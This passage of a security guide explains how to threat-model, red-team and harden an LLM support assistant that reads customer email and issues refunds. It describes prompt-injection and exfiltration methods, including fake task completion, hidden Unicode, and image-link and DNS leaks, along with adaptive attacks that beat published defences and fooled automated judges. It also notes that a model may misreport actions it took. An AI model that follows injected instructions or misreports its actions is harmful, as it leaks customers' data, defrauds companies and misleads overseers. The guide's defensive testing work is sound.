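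*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that used the same route. A researcher found it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link, but unlike EchoLeak, the attack worked only if the victim clicked. ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, used a crafted email to make the research agent visit a web address containing inbox data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request came from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and company monitoring might show nothing. OpenAI fixed the ShadowLeak flaw in early August 2025, and there was no evidence of a public campaign against users.

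These cases add two questions to the support assistant's review. The first is whether the ticket screen where staff read the assistant's replies loads remote images. If it does, data can leave without the assistant using any of the three tools. The second is whether Fernlea Chat can browse the web from Fernlea's servers. If it can, data can leave by a route that the company's network logs won't record. Each route, if it exists, would need its own row in the path table.

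### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A path table can take an afternoon, so a reviewer needs a faster way to spot dangerous designs. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", provided one in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch the data and send it out. Loading an image or showing a link for someone to click is enough to count as external communication. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such theft, and wrote that vendors usually responded by blocking the route used to send the data out.

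The support assistant has all three properties because it reads strangers' email, looks up customer records and sends replies. Removing any one of them would prevent this form of theft. The team chooses which one to remove later, when it works on limiting the damage a misled model can do.

The trifecta covers only data theft. Suppose the company built a separate refund bot that reads complaints and pays up to £30 but cannot open customer records. It passes the check because it lacks the first property, yet an attacker could still take money from it with a persuasive email. In a November 2025 post reproduced by Glama (2025), Willison acknowledged this gap and praised a newer rule from Meta for including changes of state, meaning actions that alter something outside the conversation.

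Meta's Agents Rule of Two borrows its name from a security policy of Chromium, the open-source browser project. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

The support assistant again has all three, and this time the refund tool counts toward them. Meta claims that following the rule deterministically reduces the severity of the risk, meaning that the protection comes from limiting what the agent can do and doesn't depend on catching each attack. That is an advantage over a filter, since Willison notes that vendors advertise filters that stop 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

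But two properties can be enough to cause a loss. The refund bot reads untrusted email and changes state. If the reviewer doesn't count the payment service as a sensitive system, the bot satisfies the Rule of Two but is just as easy to defraud. Meta presents the rule as protection against the highest-impact consequences, so a design that satisfies it can still need work.

The words "in one session" also leave a gap. Suppose a manager asks the assistant to review yesterday's orders and refund any that arrived late. The session involves no incoming email, so it seems to have no untrusted input, but the order records contain delivery notes that customers wrote. A reviewer using the list of writers would notice this, but one applying the rule from memory might not. Neither rule covers a downloaded model file that runs hostile code, or poisoned tickets in the adapter's training data.

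### What STRIDE, ATLAS and the OWASP lists add

Three public frameworks help a reviewer find rows that the first draft of the table missed. STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised for conventional software, lists six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The reviewer considers each kind at each arrow in the diagram. For the assistant, considering spoofing at arrow 1 leads to the forged sender address. Repudiation means that someone can deny an action because no record proves it, so the reviewer asks whether the company could show which text was in the context when the model requested a refund. A reviewer who thought only about prompt injection might miss both threats.

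The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It is more detailed than STRIDE's broad categories, so it can help a tester write the individual steps of an attack. AWS also recommends the ATLAS section on mitigations.

The lists from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, give teams common names for weaknesses. The 2025 list for language-model applications has ten entries:

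| Entry | Weakness | Where it arises in the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Email and delivery notes |
| LLM02 | Sensitive information disclosure | Customer records in replies |
| LLM03 | Supply chain | Quillmark Base and LiteLLM |
| LLM04 | Data and model poisoning | Old tickets in the adapter's training data |
| LLM05 | Improper output handling | Replies on the staff ticket screen |
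| LLM06 | Excessive agency | An email tool that accepts any recipient |
| LLM07 | System prompt leakage | Refund rules in the prompt |
| LLM08 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Search over help articles |
| LLM09 | Misinformation | An invented returns period |
| LLM10 | Unbounded consumption | Repeated calls to Fernlea Chat |

OWASP's separate list for agentic applications covers systems that plan and act through tools, so it suits the hosted model better than the ticket sorter. Teams should record the edition with every label. Reddy and Gujral mapped EchoLeak to the 2023 list, in which LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure. It means excessive agency in the 2025 list, so an engineer who sees only "LLM06" in a report could investigate the wrong problem.

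Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) judged in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that ATLAS didn't cover multi-agent systems and tools, and that OWASP covered them partly. They rated Cisco's own framework as complete on all seven dimensions compared, so their assessment is partly an argument for their product. It dates from December 2025, so a team should check the frameworks' current editions before relying on it. Cisco's taxonomy is larger, with 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques.

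A longer list can't replace the path table, because a list of weaknesses doesn't record which source reaches which sink. Before EchoLeak, Microsoft could have marked several weaknesses as covered, since it had a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a policy on approved domains. The attack bypassed all three. Reddy and Gujral map it to five OWASP entries. A team that assessed each entry separately could find a control for every one and not notice that a single attack could exploit the gaps in all of them.

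### Interviewing the engineers

The reviewer fills in most of the path table by interviewing the people who built the feature. The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions* is a public example of the questions for such an interview. When someone at the university requests a review, its cybersecurity team typically starts by going through these questions with the lead and senior developers. The questions follow the ten entries of OWASP's 2025 list, with appendices for three older entries that OWASP dropped.

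A good place for a reviewer of the support assistant to start is the sixth entry, excessive agency. The answer to "What dangerous actions can the LLM perform?" gives the list of sinks. Another question covers which unauthorised actions the team tests before each release, and the answer shows whether anyone has tried them. Under sensitive information disclosure, the university asks which external data sources the model can access and how the software enforces access rules between them. The answers fill in part of the source and control columns. An appendix adds a useful question about who reviews the logs of sensitive actions, and when.

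Other questions suit a team that trains its own model. The support engineers can't explain how Fernlea minimised its training data, and whether the model contains a watermark doesn't affect refunds. The published set has no direct question about who can write each piece of text that enters the context. The reviewer should add one, then ask the engineers to trace one hostile email through the diagram, out loud, until it reaches a tool or something stops it. If they give an answer such as "the model wouldn't do that", the reviewer should record it in the table as "none".

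### Which problems developers report

Prompt injection has taken up much of this work, but a reviewer also needs to know how often other problems occur. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected discussions from open-source AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub. They used a trained classifier to find 312,868 discussions that appeared to concern security, then read and labelled a sample of 753, allowing several labels per post.

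| Area | Labels | Share of all labels | Most frequent problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 62% | Incompatible files, frameworks or packages |
| External tools and ecosystem | 339 | 22% | Unsafe or outdated dependencies |
| Model | 164 | 11% | Harmful or uncontrolled output |
| Data | 77 | 5% | Exposure of private data |

Dependency problems appeared in 24% of the posts, and problems with model inputs and prompts in about 8%. One conventional weakness, loading files in a way that can run hostile code, came up 85 times. The researchers recorded 369 solution labels for systems and software but only 33 for models and six for data.

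The figures don't show that prompt injection is a minor risk for the support assistant. Developers report what they notice, and a crash is easier to notice than an email that changed a model's behaviour. The study counted accidental failures as security issues if they affected availability, which helps explain why incompatibility leads the table. It covered open-source projects whose models were available in January 2025, before EchoLeak became public, and did not cover private features built on hosted models. The study does support giving every AI feature the ordinary checks on packages, settings and file formats, including features that strangers can't reach.

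### Light, standard and deep review

A company with forty AI features can't fully assess each one. No published standard appears to settle how to divide them, but the Rule of Two is a workable starting point if the team corrects it for cases like the refund bot. At intake, the reviewer counts how many of the rule's three properties the feature has. Private data here means data that the writer of the untrusted text doesn't already have, and external communication includes any screen that loads remote content.

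| Review | Features that receive it | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Light | None or one of the three properties | Inventory entry, interview, and checks on packages, settings and model files |
| Standard | Two properties, unless the feature meets the condition for deep review | The light checks, a data-flow diagram, a path table and tests of the most harmful paths |
| Deep | All three properties, or untrusted text combined with an action that moves money, runs code or is hard to undo | The standard work, tests of every path with attacks that testers revise as they go, and a design review before release |

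An internal tool that rewords announcements written by employees gets a light review. The ticket sorter gets a standard one, because it reads strangers' text and changes a label that staff can correct. The refund bot and the support assistant get deep reviews, although the refund bot may have only two properties. If an engineer doesn't know whether a feature has a property, the reviewer should count it as present until someone finds out.

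The team repeats the sorting when the design changes. AWS suggests triggers such as new threat intelligence, a feature that significantly alters data flows, or a change to authentication or logging. For example, an assistant that summarises customer emails and order records for staff might qualify for a standard review, provided its screen can't load anything from outside. If an engineer later turns on remote images to show staff photographs of broken kettles, the assistant has all three properties and needs a deep review before the change ships.

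## Testing for prompt injection

The path table lists routes from an attacker's text to a harmful action, but it doesn't show how often the model would follow an instruction sent along one of them. The team finds out by attacking a copy of the feature. A successful attack proves that a path can be exploited, but repeated failures only suggest how difficult that would be. Testing therefore matters most for the rows where the team entered "none" as the existing control.

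### One test, from goal to log

To test the row in which a stranger obtains another customer's record, the tester first turns the attacker's goal into an event that software can detect. The test database contains an invented customer, Priya Nolan, whose record includes a phone number that appears nowhere else. The attack succeeds if that number leaves the company in a message, link or image request to anyone but her.

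Next, the tester chooses the channel that will carry the text, starting with email because anyone can use it. Later tests cover delivery notes, courier updates, help articles and staff notes. The tester sends a real email through the mail server instead of pasting text into the prompt, because mail software may strip hidden text, unpack an attachment or cut off a long message.

The simplest attack is a plain request for the record. An attacker can also claim a supervisor's authority, present the harmful action as a step the assistant must finish before it can help the customer, or imitate a message from the developer or a tool. They can also make it look as if the assistant has already completed its original task and should start another, or hide the instruction in invisible characters. Testers should always include the plain request, because without it they can't tell whether a disguise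 helped.

The assistant runs in a staging environment, a private copy of the production system. The copy has the same system prompt, fixed model name, filters and tool descriptions, but all its customers are invented. The payment provider's test mode accepts refunds without moving money, and outgoing mail goes to a mailbox that the team controls. The assistant should be able to read exactly the tables it could read in production, and the refund software should still enforce its £30 limit. If the engineers substituted a dummy refund tool that accepted every request, the team would learn which refund requests the model sends but not whether the company's checks would block them.

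Two control runs make the result easier to interpret. In one, the tester sends an ordinary complaint to confirm that the assistant works and doesn't look up other people's orders without being told to. In the other, the tester puts the attacker's goal into the system prompt as a legitimate instruction. If the assistant still can't send the record, perhaps because the lookup tool is broken in staging, a failed attack isn't evidence that the assistant is safe.

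For every run, the software logs the full context, the model name that the supplier returned, each tool request with its arguments and response, outgoing network traffic and the final reply. It then resets the database, because a refund or a note from one run could affect the next.

### Judging whether the attack worked

A tester should score actions and leaked data, not how compliant the reply sounds. The model can look up the record, email it to the attacker and then write a polite refusal. It can also write that it sent a record when no email went out. If the model quotes the malicious instruction in order to warn a member of staff, a keyword search may count the reply as obedience. The tester can settle these cases by checking the log, which shows which tools ran and where Priya Nolan's phone number went.

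The tester records a partial success if the model looks up a person's record but nothing leaves the company, because a better-worded email might extract the data. The tester also notes whether the model declined or a company control blocked its request, because only the control will still work after someone finds a more persuasive email.

Exact checks work well for payments and planted phone numbers. They work less well for a record that the model has paraphrased, so teams often give such cases to another LLM, an automated judge. The judge's mistakes distort the results most when few attacks succeed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the judge misses 20% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. It flags 8 of the 10 successes and about 20 of the 990 failures. The team then reports a success rate of 2.8% when the true rate is 1%, and fewer than a third of the attacks the judge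 flagged succeeded.

A team that knows both error rates can correct the reported rate by subtracting 0.02 and dividing the result by 1 − 0.20 − 0.02, which brings 2.8% back to about 1%. To estimate the error rates, people have to read a sample of the logs, including runs that the judge marked as failures, because those contain the successes it missed.

The attack can also distort the scoring. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that automated judges are models that hostile text can fool. In one experiment, an attacking program raised its score by learning to repeat a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers verified all their successful attacks by hand.

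### The DeepSeek Harness assessment

In August 2026, Ying, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested a complete agent in much this way (*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, 2026). They used a testing tool called A.I.G to examine an open-source framework for building agents from plug-in parts. They kept the framework's real agent loop and connected it to the model deepseek-v4-flash. Six tools delivered hostile content, including web pages, documents, emails and skills (reusable instructions that an agent loads for a type of task). Eight dummy tools stood in for ones that could do harm, for example by running commands or transferring money. The dummies recorded each request and returned an invented result.

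The researchers combined 16 kinds of content, two ways of delivering it, 35 attacker goals and 13 versions of the wording. They ran each of the 14,560 combinations once. For 32 of the goals, full success required a harmful tool call with the right details, such as the attacker's account number. The other three required only that the model output a chosen phrase.

An LLM judge found full success in 35.7% of the runs with phrase-only goals, but in only 2.5% of those that required an action. The overall success rate was 5.3%, and more than half of the successes came from phrase-only goals, which made up less than 9% of all runs. A team that tested only whether injected text could control the model's output would have measured a success rate about 14 times the rate for actions. The overall rate, however, hides how easily outsiders could control what the agent wrote.

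Attacks using hidden Unicode characters, which software can read but a screen doesn't display, never succeeded when the researchers used a plain-text version of the content. They succeeded in 116 of 455 runs (25.5%) when the researchers built real files and extracted the text. This is a good reason to test the support assistant with real emails and attachments.

Some disguises worked much better than others. The table gives full-success rates for content delivered as text.

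| Wording | Rule-based judge | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Pretence that the original task is finished | 16.6% | 17.0% |
| Obfuscated wording | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| Order to disregard the earlier context | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Telling a model to disregard earlier context, probably the best-known form of prompt injection, was far less effective than a plain request, perhaps because developers have trained models against it for years. A team that tried only well-known attacks could greatly overestimate how safe its assistant is.

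Ying and colleagues used two judges because each catches different things. The rule-based judge checked for specific tool calls, arguments and phrases, while the LLM judge assessed the complete log. They counted similar numbers of full successes (819 and 772), but the LLM judge counted 1,060 partial successes and the rule-based judge only 298. On obfuscated attacks, the rules sometimes matched a tool call or phrase when the LLM judge didn't find that the agent had carried out the attacker's goal. Neither judge provides the true attack success rate. The researchers recommend the rules for repeated tests and the LLM judge for choosing which logs people should read, which seems sensible.

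The 2.5% figure could be too high for a real deployment because the dummy tools performed no checks, so it includes some attempted actions that a recipient list or an approval step would have stopped. It could also be too low because the researchers chose the attack wordings in advance and didn't revise the ones that failed, which a determined attacker would do.

### What a success rate can support

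Suppose the team makes 300 attempts on one path and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. The 3/*n* shortcut from the inventory's model-alias example comes from the same equation, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. One success in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and three to about 2.6%.

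A clean result is weaker evidence if the judge misses some successful injections. If it misses 20% of them, 300 unflagged runs provide only as much evidence as 240 runs scored by a perfect judge, and the 95% upper bound on the injection success rate rises from about 1% to about 1.25%.

A defence that lets through 1% of injection attempts is still weak against an attacker who can keep sending emails. The probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After 300 attempts it is about 95%.

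Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often untrue in real tests. Suppose the tester made the 300 attempts by sending 50 different emails six times each. If an email's wording almost entirely determines whether it works, the repeats add little information, so the team has about 50 independent trials and a bound near 6%. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of attempts, *m* is the number of times each email is sent, and *r* measures how closely the results of repeats agree, from 0 to 1. If *r* is 0.5, the 300 attempts count as about 86 independent trials, which gives a bound of roughly 3.5%.

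Attacks with different wordings can also be the same attack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger collection of attacks from red-teaming (authorised attacks on one's own system) may contain the same attack many times. A tester should therefore group attacks by how they work before counting them.

The attacker's chances also change when trials aren't independent. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, operating a graphical interface without added safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. Some situations must have been much harder to attack than others, so extrapolating from the average rate overstated how often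 repeated attempts would succeed.

An upper bound also applies only to the kinds of attack the team tried. Testing three hundred weak emails can show that weak emails rarely work, but it doesn't bound a skilled attacker's success rate.

### Fixed test sets and adaptive attacks

*AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, was one of the early benchmarks that gave researchers a common set of attacks. It has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack, and puts hostile text where outside content would naturally appear. Software then inspects the simulated environment to see whether the attack worked, for example whether the agent sent an email or moved money. AgentDojo also checks whether the agent can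 achieve the attacker's goal when a user asks for it directly, as the second control run did for the support assistant.

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that their attacks were relatively simple. A fixed set is useful for comparing versions of a system, but it becomes less informative once developers have trained models or tuned filters against it. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that its models had saturated most public benchmarks for prompt injection, meaning that they scored too well for the tests to separate them. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes how it tested a model.)

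An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used such attacks on 12 published defences. Ten addressed prompt injection and two addressed jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output from the model. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

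In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed hostile text, scored the system's response, and used the most promising versions to write the next ones. In some experiments an LLM suggested the changes, while in others the researchers trained the attacking model on its scores. They also ran a competition for human attackers. The table lists the results of automated search against seven of the injection defences.

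| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks part of the prompt with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard | Use a separate model to flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | 71% |
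| MELON | Runs the model again with a harmless request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. These differences are the best argument against relying on a fixed test set. They can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and methods and warn that the figures aren't necessarily comparable. The tests also predate the models of 2026, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a current product.

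The attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues had plenty of computing power, and those who faced a detector could see its confidence score. A sceptic could call these advantages unrealistic, since someone attacking the support assistant would see only its replies. Nasr and colleagues answer that security research normally assumes an attacker who knows the design, because the aim is to measure the defence rather than the attacker's ignorance. That assumption is right for a deep review. The researchers who found EchoLeak spent about three months studying Copilot from outside, and the team can give its own testers the same kind of knowledge in an afternoon.

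After each failure, the tester reads the log and changes one thing. If the model looked up Priya Nolan's record but didn't send it, the tester keeps the part of the email that worked and changes the reason it gives for sending the record. If a filter stopped the message, the tester rewrites it as ordinary business correspondence. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks on detectors looked harmless out of context. The team should set a limit before testing, for example three days and 2,000 attempts per path, and report it with the result, because "no success after 2,000 revised attempts" is much more informative than "passed".

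### Injection figures in system cards

Developers now publish results that a buyer can use, provided the buyer checks how many attempts each test allowed and which safeguards were on. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes tests with fixed and adaptive attacks. The adaptive attacks come from Shade, a tool from the AI safety start-up Gray Swan. The safeguards in the coding tests are probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The table also includes a browser test from the July card. That test used a stronger combination of safeguards: probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

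| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, fixed attacks | 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success | No figure |
| Fable 5.1, coding, earlier Shade | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger Shade | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
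| Opus 5, coding, stronger Shade | 200 per scenario | 90.93% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios | 18.21% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios |
| Opus 5, browser (July) | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | No successes in 129 scenarios |

The same model can look almost immune or badly exposed, depending on the test. Fable 5.1's 1.0% rate comes from 1,804 known attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they had worked on several models. The 56.87% rate comes from an attacker that trained on the same scenarios it later attacked. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model because real attackers usually don't know the target system and they risk detection with each attempt. That is a fair point about the absolute rates, but someone attacking the support assistant can send emails from many addresses and learn from each reply, and may face little risk of detection if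 nobody at the company reads the logs.

The share of attempts that succeed is a better guide to the risk from a single hostile email, while the share of scenarios broken at least once better reflects the risk from a persistent attacker. With probes on, the stronger Shade succeeded in 12.80% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 but broke 36 of 40 scenarios at least once. The probes greatly reduced successful attempts but protected only two more scenarios.

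Anthropic's figures also show why a team should test the whole system. A separate classifier for cyber misuse sent many of the coding requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the earlier Shade test, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses to requests for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests directly, and none of the attacks in those requests succeeded. The published 9.26% therefore mostly measures Opus 4.8. It still applies to a customer whose requests would be routed the same way, but it is a poor guide to Fable 5.1 in a feature that rarely triggers the classifier.

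Opus 5's scores changed similarly. In coding without probes, the earlier Shade attacker's success rate against it was 0.56% in the July card and 2.68% in the September card, after Anthropic began to include these diversions. The success rate of Gray Swan's fixed attacks within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, while the benchmark grew from 28 scenarios to 37 and Anthropic enabled the classifiers. A buyer who compared one model's July score with another's September score could pick the weaker model.

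Figures from other developers need the same scrutiny. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), a secondhand account, reports that OpenAI measured 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection. The indirect figure is the relevant one for the support assistant. If it is the share of single attempts that fail, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

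Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker allows a broader comparison. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on reporting by TechCrunch, says that within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind Gemini. A gap as large as the one between Gemini and Nemotron is a good reason to prefer one model for the support assistant. Smaller differences shouldn't decide the choice, and no supplier's test includes the company's own prompt, tools or refund rules.

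### What human testers add

Automated search can try thousands of wordings overnight, but only for the goal and channel someone gave it. A person can notice that the test has missed something. For example, a member of the support team might know which complaints usually get paid without questions.

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's testers draw eight lessons from red-teaming more than 100 products. They describe AI red-teaming as emulating real-world attacks on end-to-end systems, which goes beyond safety benchmarks for a model alone. They describe threats using a common scheme, which they illustrate with case studies. They also acknowledge healthy scepticism about how well current red-teaming works. The paper is useful as a record of practitioners' experience, but a company's description of its own work can't establish how many flaws its testers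 missed.

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with automated search more directly. More than 500 people entered their competition, which had $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it handled their text. Together they beat every challenge. On a selected subset, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the contestants collectively in all of them. The comparison favours people somewhat, because hundreds of contestants had more chances to find a weakness than one search program. It still shows that a failed automated search is weak evidence that a defence works.

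A product-security team can use the same approach with far fewer people than the 500 contestants. Nasr and colleagues advise people who design a defence to try to break it themselves, and they want human attackers to have full details of the defences. For the support assistant, a security engineer and an experienced support agent could spend two days with the path table, the staging system and live logs. They should start with the paths where automated attacks achieved partial success. When they find a new method, the search program can try variations of it.

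The competition counted an attack only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. That rule doesn't suit a company, because if the support assistant pays a fraudulent refund and then crashes before replying, the company has still lost the money.

### Keeping a regression suite

After the campaign, the team builds a regression suite, which is a set of attacks it can rerun on later versions. Each case contains the original email or file, the path it tests, the dummy data, the expected result and the check for whether the attack succeeded. The team keeps the successful attacks, the partial successes and at least one case for every row in the path table. It also includes ordinary customer emails, because attacks alone would not reveal a filter that blocks legitimate complaints. Since the suite contains working attacks, only the people who need it should have access.

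Some cases test ordinary software and should never fail. If the refund tool pays £31 when the limit is £30, that one failure is enough to stop the release. For cases that depend on the model's behaviour, the team needs to run each case repeatedly and compare failure rates between releases. If the old release fails in 6 of 300 runs and the new one in 12, the rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, but the difference could easily be chance. To have an 80% probability of detecting such an increase at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 1,100 independent runs on each release. That is too many runs for every case, so the team should concentrate on the paths with the most harmful outcomes.

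Ying and colleagues recommend rerunning selected cases after a change to prompts, tools, skills, file parsers, model providers or authorisation policy. The team should keep the same judge between releases, since a new judge alone could change the success rate. If it has to replace the judge, it can run the old and new judges on the same saved logs and measure the difference.

Because a regression suite is a fixed test set, engineers who see the same failures repeatedly may adjust the prompt until those particular emails stop working. The team can keep some cases hidden from the engineers and add new attacks from each adaptive campaign, after removing near-duplicates. It should keep most old attacks, even those that have stopped working. In its browser tests for the September card, Anthropic reused attacks that its testers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7, and the attacks still succeeded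 against more recent models without additional safeguards.

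## Limiting the damage a misled model can do

Adaptive attackers broke most of the defences researchers tested, so a reviewer has to assume that some injected instructions will reach the support assistant and work. The damage they do then depends on the ordinary software that receives the model's tool requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that defences inside the model are unlikely to be dependable against a powerful adversary, and that engineers should harden the whole system while accepting that some of its parts are unreliable. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets the strict goal that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The same limits have to cover cases with no attacker present, because agents also misuse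 tools through misalignment, hallucination or simple error, as *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out.

To test the limits, a tester replaces the model in Fernlea Chat with a short script that sends the tool requests an attacker would want, such as a lookup of Priya Nolan's order or twenty refunds in a row. Because the limits are ordinary code, a single accepted request counts as a failure.

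*Bounded Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to a system that enforces permissions in code. The test uses a compromised model and 609 pairs of tasks and injected goals from AgentDojo. Even with no defence, some harmful tool calls ran without counting as successful attacks, because the data they needed wasn't yet in the agent's context. A tester should therefore set up the data in advance and record whether the software accepted each request.

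### Permissions, tools and destinations

In the original design, the assistant reads the customer database through one shared account that can open every record. For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking for the customer's credentials before an action, or blocking access to anyone else's data for the whole session. Email makes this harder because a sender address can be forged. The company can accept an address if the mail server confirms that the message came from the domain it claims and the address matches a customer account, although an intruder in the customer's mailbox would still pass this check. Anyone who fails it gets a link to log in. The lookup service then returns only the verified customer's orders, whatever order number the model supplies. To test this, the tester opens a ticket as one invented customer and has the script request another's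 record.

The email tool needs a similar change, from `send_email(to, subject, body)`, which lets the model choose any recipient, to `reply_to_ticket(body)`, which has the software fill in the address. Together, the two changes remove one part of the lethal trifecta, because the assistant no longer has private data that the recipient isn't entitled to see. The reviewer should also read the code behind each tool and check what its password or key permits. A lookup tool that only reads orders shouldn't have a key that can edit them.

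Limits on individual calls can miss a harmful sequence of calls. Odersky and colleagues describe an agent that reads a secret in one step and sends it out in a later one, with permission for both. The team can guard against this by restricting where data can go. The assistant's server needs to reach a few company systems, the payment provider and Fernlea, and the firewall can block everything else. From that server, the tester tries an unlisted web address, an approved site that redirects elsewhere, and a DNS lookup, which can carry data in the name being looked up. The EchoLeak attack sent data out through an approved service, so the team needs to scrutinize each approved destination too. A firewall also can't ensure that the contents of permitted traffic are safe. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if outgoing email is allowed, an attacker can still use an injected prompt to send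 sensitive data in a plausible message. The company also turns off any browsing that Fernlea Chat can do from Fernlea's own servers.

Replies can leak data through links and images, as the Copilot attacks showed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that non-printing characters can also hide data in an ordinary-looking email. The assistant's software should strip those characters, show replies to staff as plain text, and insert links only from a fixed list of help pages. To test these measures, the tester has the script return a reply containing a remote image, a link with a phone number in its address, web-page code and non-printing characters, then inspects the sent email, the staff screen and the network log.

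The assistant doesn't run generated code. If the engineers later add a tool that does, it should run the code in a sandbox, a closed environment with no passwords and only the connections the code needs. The output still needs checking, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that sandboxed code can leak data through its results.

Finally, each ticket should start with an empty context. Engineers may add a memory so that the assistant recognises returning customers, or reuse stored replies to save money, and either can carry one customer's text into another's conversation. To check for this, the tester plants a unique phrase in one customer's ticket, processes a second customer's ticket, and searches the second ticket's context for the phrase. Running the two tickets at the same time is also worthwhile, because some bugs mix up customers only when the system is busy.

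### The refund tool before and after

The original refund tool accepted an order number, an amount up to £30 and the payee's bank details, and the model chose all three. The redesigned tool accepts only an item from the ticket's order and a reason code. The refund software applies these rules:

- the order must belong to the verified sender;
- the amount is the price paid for the item, up to £30;
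- the money goes back to the original payment card;
- each item qualifies once, and each customer can receive at most £30 in 90 days;
- the assistant can pay out at most £600 a day across all customers.

Requests that break a rule go to a member of staff.

| Harm | Original tool | Redesigned tool |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger with no order collects money | £30 per request | Not possible through this tool |
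| An attacker diverts a refund on someone else's order | £30 per request | Not possible, because the money returns to the buyer's card |
| A customer repeats a claim twenty times | £600 | At most £30 in 90 days |
| A customer lies about a broken item | Up to £30 | Up to £30 |
| An attacker uses many real accounts | No overall limit | £600 a day |
| An attacker uses up the daily limit | Not applicable | Honest customers wait for staff |

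The lying customer doesn't need prompt injection, and might fool a person just as easily. The redesign created the harm in the last row. If honest refunds average £360 a day, a £600 daily limit leaves room for a busy day, and an alert at £450 gives someone time to investigate before refunds stop.

The script should try £30.01, a negative amount and an item that staff have already refunded. It should also send twenty valid requests for the same item at the same moment. If the software checks the customer's total before it records each payment, all twenty could pass.

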